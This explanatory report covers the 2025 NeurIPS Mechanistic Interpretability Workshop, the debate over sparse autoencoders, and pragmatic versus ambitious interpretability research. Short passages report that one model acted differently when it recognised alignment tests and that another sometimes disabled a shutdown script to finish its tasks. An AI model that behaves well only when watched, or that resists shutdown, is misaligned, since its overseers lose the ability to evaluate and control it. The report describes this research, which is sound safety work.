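# The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego

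## From the first workshop in 2024 to the call for papers in 2025

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is a one-day research meeting about the inner workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Its second edition took place on Sunday 7 December 2025 at the San Diego Convention Center, on the last day of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno for a third edition in 2026. They designed the third meeting around a debate over the field's goals. Some researchers want a nearly complete explanation of how a network computes, while others would accept a partial understanding that helps with a practical problem, such as detecting a model that deceives its users.

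### What the field studies

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and passes the results on. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs are good. The model's engineers can therefore print out every number in it and still not know how it works.

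Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and activations to explain how it produces its behaviour. An activation is the list of numbers, one per neuron, that a layer computes for a given input. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. Researchers search them for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as directions in activation space.

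A layer with two neurons shows what "direction" means here and why it causes trouble. Each activation is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose the network has to track three properties of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is computer code and whether it is about law. There are too few neurons for each property to have its own, but each can have its own direction if the three arrows are 120 degrees apart, say (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. A property's score is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in that property's arrow, and a score below zero counts as "absent". A French text that is neither code nor about law gives the activation (1, 0). It scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two, so only French counts as present. The layer has stored three features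 in two neurons. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap.

Because the arrows overlap, features that occur together interfere with each other. A French text about law gives the sum of two arrows, (0.5, −0.87), which scores 0.5 for French and 0.5 for law, half of what each would score alone. A text with all three properties gives (0, 0), the same as a text with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. It also prevents anyone from understanding the network one neuron at a time, because the first neuron goes up for French and down for both code and law, and so has no single meaning. A real model has thousands of neurons in a layer, and nobody knows the list of features in advance.

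The idea that large networks work like this is still a hypothesis, as it was in 2024. The organisers of the first workshop wrote on the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) site that networks "seem to" hold more features than they have dimensions, and they included the question "Are activations sparse linear combinations of features?" in their list of mysteries. The answer matters for reverse engineering a network. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats decomposing the network into parts as the first step, and under superposition the neurons are the wrong parts. In 2024 much of the hope for finding better ones rested on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set.

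### Vienna, July 2024

Workshops are the informal part of a machine learning conference. The main conference publishes finished papers after a long review, while workshops are for "in-person discussion of work in progress and future directions", according to the NeurIPS (2025) call for workshops. NeurIPS expects organisers to leave plenty of free time between sessions for people to talk. It also credits good workshops with helping to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks", a role that suited mechanistic interpretability fairly well.

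Like most such meetings, this one is non-archival. The organisers review and select papers but do not formally publish them in proceedings, so authors can submit the same work to a conference or journal. This gives young researchers an easy way to get comments and an audience, but it complicates counting papers, since many workshop papers are also submitted elsewhere. The Vienna organisers allowed papers under review elsewhere but not those already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. By the spring of 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) was inviting work "at any stage", including papers that the main conference had already accepted.

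The first workshop was held on 27 July 2024 at ICML, another large machine learning conference, in one room of the Messe Wien congress centre. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of seven organisers, announced it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) as the first academic workshop on the subject and called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". Much of the work had developed outside universities, and the organisers complained on their site that industry and academia were working in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terminology. The workshop's stated purpose was to bring the two together.

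The organisers defined the subject as reverse engineering the algorithms inside networks into mechanisms that a person can understand, often by finding "circuits", groups of components that together carry out one behaviour. They pointed to progress on several puzzles, including grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples starts to solve new ones late in training.

The call for papers had six topics:

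- techniques, including ways to evaluate existing ones;
- exploratory analysis of what is inside a network, in the manner of a biologist;
- decoding superposition;
- applications to real problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards);
- scaling and automation, to depend less on slow human labour;
- basic science, meaning questions such as whether features and circuits are the right way to think about models at all.

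The organisers also asked for rigorous negative results, software, tutorials and position pieces. For applications, they wanted cases in which mechanistic interpretability provides value "in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing or finetuning baselines". A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept they have chosen in advance. Finetuning is further training of the model. Both are inexpensive to run, and neither needs a theory of what the network is doing. The organisers noted in these founding documents that critics accused the field of picking easy toy tasks, and they asked whether anyone could show it winning "a fair fight".

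David Bau of Northeastern University opened the day. Asma Ghandeharioun spoke in the afternoon, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, gave the last talk by video link. The panelists were Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind.

The organisers gave $1,750 in prize money. First prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and second to *InversionView*, a method for reading information out of activations. The other three winners all dealt with whether the field's methods could be trusted. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which took third prize, tested one of the field's central ideas. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which received an honourable mention, dealt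 with problems in using counterfactuals, the "what if this part had been different?" experiments on which a lot of circuit research depends. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, which also received an honourable mention, was about how to tell whether sparse autoencoders and related methods are improving.

### The 2025 call

NeurIPS accepted workshop proposals until 30 May 2025 and notified applicants of its decision on 4 July. On 13 July, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop sent its call for papers to its newsletter subscribers. Authors could submit short papers of up to 4 pages or long papers of up to 9, while the Vienna workshop had allowed 4 or 8. The deadline was 22 August, the date NeurIPS had suggested to all its workshops.

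The call was two sentences long, and the second gave the criterion for papers. The organisers would welcome anything whose authors argued convincingly that it furthered the field, by which they meant work that helps to "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". They referred readers to a separate page for topics. The 2024 call had listed six topics first and ended by inviting "anything else" that moved the field forward.

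The wording also changed. Nanda's 2024 announcement asked for work that brings "a principled understanding of model internals". In the 2025 sentence, the internals are instead a means of understanding the network. This changes which papers get in. Suppose someone trains a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model is about to state a falsehood. The probe doesn't explain how the network produces the falsehood, so it hardly counts as reverse engineering, and in the 2024 call linear probing was the competing method that mechanistic work had to outperform. Under the 2025 wording, the same paper has a good case for inclusion because it uses internal states to learn something about the model.

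A study that puts ten thousand questions to a chatbot and sorts the answers still falls outside the scope because it uses no internal states, even if it teaches us a lot about the chatbot. A paper that alters activations to make a model more polite does use them, but on a strict reading it qualifies only if it explains what doing so revealed about the model. The organisers can hardly have meant "internal states" to cover activations but not weights, as it literally would, because the front page of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) site includes "weights and activations" in its description of the field.

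A sentence in a newsletter is weak evidence, and the 2024 organisers were also open to other kinds of work. Nanda told authors then that their work need not be "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The 2025 front page still describes understanding the internals first and using that understanding afterwards. But it no longer includes the phrase about reverse engineering algorithms, which defined the subject in Vienna. It gives a broader aim, methods for analysing a model's internals and gaining insight into its behaviour, and lists the detection of "sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior" among the reasons for wanting them. The Vienna introduction referred more loosely to high-stakes situations and undesirable behaviour.

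Submissions opened on 5 August. In that day's newsletter, the workshop repeated the test, promised "an expansive view of what furthering the field can mean", and welcomed papers still under review for the main NeurIPS conference. It also appealed for reviewers, as it had in July, this time addressing anyone who had ever written a paper in the field. Authors had 17 days to submit, the same as for Vienna, but the call for papers had come out well over three weeks before submissions opened.

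NeurIPS had set aside Saturday 6 and Sunday 7 December for workshops. On 28 August the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop told subscribers that it would meet on the Saturday. On 6 September they corrected the date and apologised, explaining that they had believed the original day was firm but NeurIPS had just moved them to the Sunday. Reviewing ran until 22 September, the NeurIPS deadline. That day Ilija Lichkovski posted *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025), a short notice announcing that the workshop had selected a paper Lichkovski wrote with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo as a spotlight.

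The last preparation was a public directory of researchers. In *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), a newsletter of 14 November, Nanda invited them to add their names so that they could find each other earlier in the week, before the workshop on the final day. A neighbouring NeurIPS workshop, CogInterp, ran during the same hours, so people interested in the subject had to choose between the two. CogInterp's organisers wanted to use the tools of cognitive science and placed their work between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability.

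### Organisers and submissions

NeurIPS lists twelve organisers for the 2025 workshop, and the workshop's own site lists thirteen. Eleven people are on both lists.

| Organiser | Position in 2025 | Also organised Vienna | Official lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | yes | both |
| Andrew Lee | Harvard, postdoctoral researcher | no | both |
| Andy Arditi | Northeastern University, PhD student | no | both |
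| Stefan Heimersheim | FAR.AI | no | both |
| Anna Soligo | Imperial College London, PhD student | no | both |
| Martin Wattenberg | Harvard and Google DeepMind | no | both |
| Atticus Geiger | Pr(Ai)²R Group | yes | both |
| Julius Adebayo | Guide Labs, founder | no | both |
| Kayo Yin | UC Berkeley, PhD student | yes | both |
| Fazl Barez | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | yes | both |
| Lawrence Chan | METR | yes | both |
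| Sarah Wiegreffe | – | no | NeurIPS only |
| Jemima Jones | Operations lead | no | workshop site only |
| Matthew Wearden | MATS, London director | no | workshop site only |

Jones ran operations, and Wearden directs the London branch of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The most likely explanation for those two is that the site credits people who helped to run the event, while NeurIPS lists the scientific organisers. That does not explain the discrepancy over Wiegreffe, whom one would expect both to list.

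Five of the seven Vienna organisers returned, but Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Max Tegmark of MIT did not. The committee's members came from five universities, one large company and several small organisations, including FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Nobody from Anthropic was on the committee, although Olah was again a speaker. Nanda, Heimersheim, Wattenberg and Geiger had also co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with many others, so some of the people who chose the papers had already published their views on what the field should work on.

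The Vienna workshop received 143 submissions, which the 2025 site rounds to "140+", and accepted 93 of them, or 65 percent. About seventeen months later, the San Diego workshop received 320, more than twice as many. The field's rapid growth probably explains most of the increase. The broader criteria for papers may also have helped, as may the non-archival rule, which let authors submit work already written for NeurIPS. The organisers did not give the number of accepted papers on the site's front page or in their newsletters, so it is unclear whether San Diego was more selective than Vienna.

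## Doubts about sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's change of course

By July 2025, when the call for papers went out, researchers had compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler tools on practical tasks, and the simpler tools had mostly performed better. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, cut back that work in March 2025. In December, six days before the workshop, the team published a general argument for judging interpretability research by practical tests.

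### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b). Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results (usually with a constant) to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

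loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. The right-hand term is a penalty that pushes most feature strengths to zero. It is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe this formula in *Position*, along with a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

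The two-neuron layer from the previous section shows why the penalty matters. Suppose an SAE has learned the three arrows for French (1, 0), code (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87), and uses them in both encoder and decoder with no offsets. An ordinary French text has the activation (1, 0). The encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns this into f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0), a perfect copy. But the strengths (2, 1, 1) also give a perfect copy, because the three arrows add up to zero. The descriptions "French" and "very French, and also code and law" therefore both have zero error, but with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

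The French text about law has the activation (0.5, −0.87), and the encoder gives it f = (0.5, 0, 0.5). Those are the right two features at half strength, so the copy is (0.25, −0.43). The squared error is about 0.25 and the loss 0.35. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this copy but distort the one for ordinary French, which would become (2, 0). If French legal texts are rare, training will mostly leave the error on them uncorrected.

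The SAEs in the tests below had between 16,000 and about a million features for a single layer. Training them requires no labeled text. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a description of it, or have a language model write one. Much of the method's appeal was that it offered a list of the model's concepts to people who did not know what to look for.

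### Probes and steering vectors

To build a linear probe for French legal texts, for example, a researcher labels examples and trains a list of weights and a threshold. In the toy layer, the weights (0.5, −0.87) and a threshold of 0.75 separate a French legal text, which scores 1, from an ordinary French text and an English legal text, which each score 0.5.

No such probe on the SAE's features would work. The features' strengths are (1, 0, 0) for French alone, (0, 0, 1) for law alone and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for both. Whatever weights the probe gives to French and law, its score for the combined text is halfway between its scores for the other two, so it can't be higher than both. The activation contained the information, but the encoder lost it when ReLU set the negative score for code to zero. A larger SAE might use a fourth feature for legal French, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because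 it doesn't depend on which concepts people will later care about.

A steering vector is used to change an activation rather than read it. One way to get such a vector is to take the average activation on texts with a property and subtract the average on texts without it. Here, the activation for the French legal text minus that for the English one is (0.5, −0.87) − (−0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0). Subtracting this vector from the French text's activation gives the later layers the same activation they would have received for the English text.

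### The tests of 2025

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them should work well even when data is scarce or misleading, because it has fewer accidental patterns to pick up. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They trained ordinary probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

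To imitate a practitioner with several tools, the researchers chose the method that did best on each dataset's validation data and scored it on unseen test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not help when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on texts translated into French, because it responded to the English phrase.

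The one promising result came when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use features from the whole text instead of only its last token, which raised their win rate from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that results in favour of SAEs kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

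A reader of that post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison, because some of the 113 concepts may be mixtures of many basic features, like legal French above, or may not exist as directions in the chosen layer. This seems right, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. It is better evidence about usefulness. As someone replied in the same thread, an SAE that captures the model's concepts and "not the things we want" is still less useful for practical work.

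In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task more relevant to safety, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They used the chat version of the same model. The training examples were harmful and harmless requests. Some were disguised with jailbreaks, and others were harmless but looked alarming, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-looking text. The hardest test used different datasets and new disguises. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on this test. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fit them and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the hardest test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

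They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's copies of the activations. These scored about 0.04 to 0.05 points lower on the new examples than probes trained on the originals, so the SAE was discarding relevant information, as in the toy layer. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though it did not call the method useless. One SAE feature had shown the researchers that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this flaw, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs.

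Nanda co-wrote both studies. The third came from a different group, which included Atticus Geiger, another of the San Diego organisers. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features and had a language model write texts with and without each one. They tested detection and steering on two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one lowered it sharply.

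| Method | Detection (1 = perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from poor descriptions of the features, since choosing the feature with labelled examples nearly closed the gap. Choosing it this way did not improve steering. Simple steering vectors also did poorly, scoring about a quarter as high as prompting the model. The linear probe was excellent at detection but the worst at steering.

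Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered the explanation that some features mainly respond to patterns in the input while others push the model towards certain words, and few do both. Keeping only features with a clear effect on the output raised the SAE score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of the larger model. LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, scored 0.60 there and prompting scored 1.08. The filter appears to drop concepts whose features fail it, so these averages may not cover the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later also came close to LoRA's performance by using labelled data to choose and describe features. The evidence against SAE steering was therefore less conclusive than the evidence against SAE probes.

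### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but dispute how broadly they apply. In all of these tests, someone names a concept in advance and the method has to detect or produce it. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, researchers can train an SAE on headlines, pick out the features that predict clicks and read their descriptions. In one study, this approach produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful.

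They also cite Anthropic's research on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, a tool related to the SAE showed features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it", so the model was planning its rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" could have found this, but only if researchers had already thought to look for that word.

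Mistakes also matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the texts about protests is a bad detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that protests attract clicks, which they can check on the headlines themselves. But discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, then found the same flaw by looking at which words activated an ordinary probe. They did think the SAE made this considerably easier, and that the ordinary probe might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern. Peng and colleagues are therefore probably right that SAEs are better suited to exploration, but there was still little evidence of a large advantage.

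### The DeepMind team's pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team itself took a similar view of SAEs in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. By then it was also giving up the larger goal of near-complete reverse engineering of networks. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The central idea is the proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test directly yet. The team regretted having judged its SAE work by the two parts of the loss function, sparsity and how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later supported this concern. In an experiment with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features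 while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations.

The programme still allows research driven by curiosity. Researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. If there is none, they should normally move on. They should also try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

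Google DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, which made the model less likely to recognise a test. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, which would confound the result, but thought this unlikely.

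The example supports simple methods more than planning around proxy tasks. Lindsey's project began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. The team itself reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way.

Much of the work the team wanted to see more of is called model biology, the study of a trained model's high-level behaviour and its causes without requiring a complete account of its mechanism. In one case, the team's researchers asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The study did not use the model's internal states, so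 it would have fallen outside the wording of the San Diego call, even though Nanda was one of the workshop's organisers. The team acknowledged that its proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability.

Other researchers had also been moving towards applications. In July 2025, the ICML conference in Vancouver hosted a workshop called Actionable Interpretability, about using findings on how models work to make practical improvements. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, lists earlier successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a better classifier. The DeepMind team named Potts among those who had already made some of its arguments.

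### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied on 5 December, two days before the workshop, with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which expressed Gao's personal opinion. Gao compared partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger shows all at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected future AI to look very different from current models, and argued that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

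In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid tangled features by training a different kind of model from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

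The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head, which copies information between positions in a text, carries the type of mark to the end of the string. Fixing every node outside such circuits at its average value left performance on the tasks intact, while removing only the circuits' nodes greatly reduced it.

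Another circuit estimates how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness.

Weight-sparse models have serious limits. The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they thought such models would probably never match the most capable ones. To get around this, they proposed training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations, but those results were preliminary. In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*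 extended the analysis to single weights.

### Disagreements of fact and of priority

Part of this dispute is about how to spend researchers' time, which the experiments described here can't settle. The DeepMind team wanted research to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the chance of very powerful AI within two to five. It called reverse engineering "one bet among several" and argued that the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good working on something else. Gao preferred "big bets with big payoffs" while admitting that full understanding might be impossible.

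A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought choosing projects for their expected impact would crowd out important science, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The team conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but believed the field already did too much of it.

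The team and Gao also disagreed on factual questions. The team saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become efficient enough to use at the frontier. Gao thought it feasible to extend the sparse method to existing models, or at least to small parts of them. The evidence available in December 2025 favored the team, since Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results from their bridges, but more experiments could change that.

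It is harder to test whether partial methods will keep working. One of Gao's commenters argued that if developers use a signal inside a model to correct its behaviour, training may end up hiding the signal, and that a deeper understanding would be less vulnerable to this. Another doubted that "full human understanding" of a large model made sense, because no person could hold that much detail in mind. This commenter also asked why the ambitious side's work shouldn't be called pragmatic if it settled for explanations that were merely more reliable.

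The two sides were closer on how to recognise progress. Gao also wanted measurable results, mainly tests of whether an explanation accounts for everything the model does on a task. Google DeepMind wanted ambitious work to be tested on tasks, but it counted correctly predicting a model's behaviour as a task, and mentioned handmade inputs designed to trick the model. The prediction about long lists fits that description. The team would still object to the use of very small models, which it considered too different from frontier systems to be a good place to start.

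## Talks, papers and prizes on 7 December 2025

The workshop ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Sunday, 7 December, in Room 30A-E of the convention center. The keynote speakers were Chris Olah of Anthropic, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce. There were at least two poster sessions, since NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025) lists a second one. The front page of the workshop's website names no prize winners, panelists or contributed talks.

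Lee and Arcuschin Moreno reported that more than 600 people attended, about one in forty of the record 26,000 at NeurIPS that year. NeurIPS ran at least two dozen other workshops during the same hours. Some covered related subjects, such as the geometry of neural representations, or what transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can and cannot compute.

### The mood of the week

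NBC News reported in *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* that how the most advanced models work was one of the most discussed subjects of the conference. Gao, who had conceded that full understanding might be impossible, discussed the case for it there in person. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, thought it was probably impossible. Gleave suspected that deep-learning models have no simple explanation, and that nobody could therefore reverse engineer a large one in a form that people could follow. Gleave still expected researchers to learn a good deal about how models behave, and thought this would help companies build more reliable systems.

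Shriyash Upadhyay, a co-founder of the interpretability company Martian, told NBC News that the field was still working out what its subject was, and compared it to physics at the stage of asking whether electrons exist, long before trying to measure them more precisely. At the conference, Martian launched a $1 million prize for interpretability research.

The dispute continued at the workshop. According to a Timaeus researcher who attended all day Sunday, the main talks either described the field's difficulties, following Google DeepMind's change of course, or offered a counterpoint and a way forward. The researcher found the talks very interesting but not exactly uplifting, and could not tell which view was more common among attendees.

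Timaeus bases its work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Speakers mentioned the theory twice as an example of ambitious interpretability. This is the impression of one person from Timaeus, who had good reason to notice, but it suggests that supporters of ambitious interpretability had examples besides Gao's sparse models.

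### Olah and Kim look back

Olah spoke by video link, as in Vienna. NeurIPS lists the talk as Olah (2025), *Reflections on Interpretability*. Stevinson, a researcher who presented three papers at the workshop, described it in a short post, *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), as an account of Anthropic's interpretability journey. Stevinson named this talk and Kim's as favourites of the conference.

The organisers decorated the workshop's website with pictures of "curve detectors" from early mechanistic interpretability research. A curve detector is a neuron in an image network that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Researchers can describe what a single neuron of this kind does, but superposition often prevents this for other neurons.

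Kim (2025) promised "15 Years of Research in 15 Mins" in *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability*. Stevinson thought the summary was brilliant.

A Pareto frontier is a way to compare options on several measures without combining the measures into one score. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. In the AxBench results from the previous section, prompting was best at steering and the difference between averages was best at detection, so both are on the frontier. The linear probe is not, because the difference between averages beats it on both measures. The SAE isn't either, even with features chosen from labelled examples, because prompting beats it on both.

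Which methods are on the frontier depends on what the benchmark measures. If AxBench had also scored methods on finding concepts that nobody had named in advance, the SAE would probably have been on the frontier.

### Schwettmann's alternative to both camps

Kim and Schwettmann had both spoken in July at the Actionable Interpretability workshop, where ICML listed Schwettmann's subject as "AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems". In San Diego, Schwettmann (2025) again spoke about using AI to do some of the interpreting, in a talk titled *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*.

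A post with the same title, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, presents the idea partly as a response to Nanda and Gao. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour and data, and with tackling specific problems more directly, such as models whose stated reasoning does not match what they are doing. The ambitious side gets credit for recognising that much of what happens in a network is compositional, meaning that the network builds complicated things from simpler parts that it reuses.

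Compositionality can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a model can discuss 30 subjects in 20 languages. A researcher who treats every combination separately has 600 things to explain. If the model handles language and subject with separate parts, there are only 50, plus an account of how they combine. The post criticizes pragmatic interpretability for giving this structure too little weight, and says ambitious interpretability "feels very indirect and potentially impossible".

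The proposed alternative is to train an AI assistant to do the interpreting. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published on 18 December, eleven days after the workshop, describes such an assistant. Schwettmann was one of its five authors, and it is the closest written counterpart to the keynote.

Earlier attempts to automate interpretability mostly relied on hand-designed agents, AI systems that propose a hypothesis about what some activations do and then test it. Huang and colleagues instead trained an assistant. It translates the activations of the model under study into a short list of concepts that a person can read, then uses the list to answer a question about the model's behaviour. Training rewards the assistant for predicting that behaviour accurately. The researchers can check its predictions by running the model, so they do not need people to write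 correct explanations for it to learn from.

The researchers call the short list a communication bottleneck. It keeps the assistant from going straight from activations to answers, which would leave people with two networks to understand instead of one. Someone who doubts an answer can at least look at the concepts behind it.

SAE training, by contrast, rewards accurate copying whether or not the details affect what the model does. The SAE in the toy example copied French legal texts badly. If a chatbot added a disclaimer only to such texts, an assistant trained to predict disclaimers would keep getting the answer wrong until its list included the combination of French and law. But training on predictions does little to make the assistant record details that don't affect the behaviour it learns to predict, so researchers would have to choose the training questions carefully if they wanted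 it to find problems that nobody had thought of.

Huang and colleagues found that their assistants became more accurate and more interpretable with more training. The assistants could also reveal information that the model hid or failed to report, including jailbreaks, secret hints and implanted concepts. Implanted concepts make a good test because the researchers who implanted them know the right answer in advance.

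A concept list still needs checking. The training rewards correct predictions, so a concept might carry more information than its description mentions, giving a reader the right answer with a misleading reason for it. The assistant is also a neural network, so relying on it means trusting one poorly understood system to report on another. A list of concepts does not show how one leads to the next, so it would only partly satisfy researchers who want to know how the model computes its answers. The approach therefore looks closer to the pragmatic side than its presentation as an alternative to both suggests. Its success depends on a measurable task, and the DeepMind team had already accepted the prediction of a model's behaviour as such a task.

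### Superposition as a weakness

The posters also included basic research on superposition. One of the papers Stevinson presented was about adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that cause a network to make a mistake. According to the paper, these attacks systematically exploit the interference between features that share neurons, which explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another and why some classes of input are easier to attack than others.

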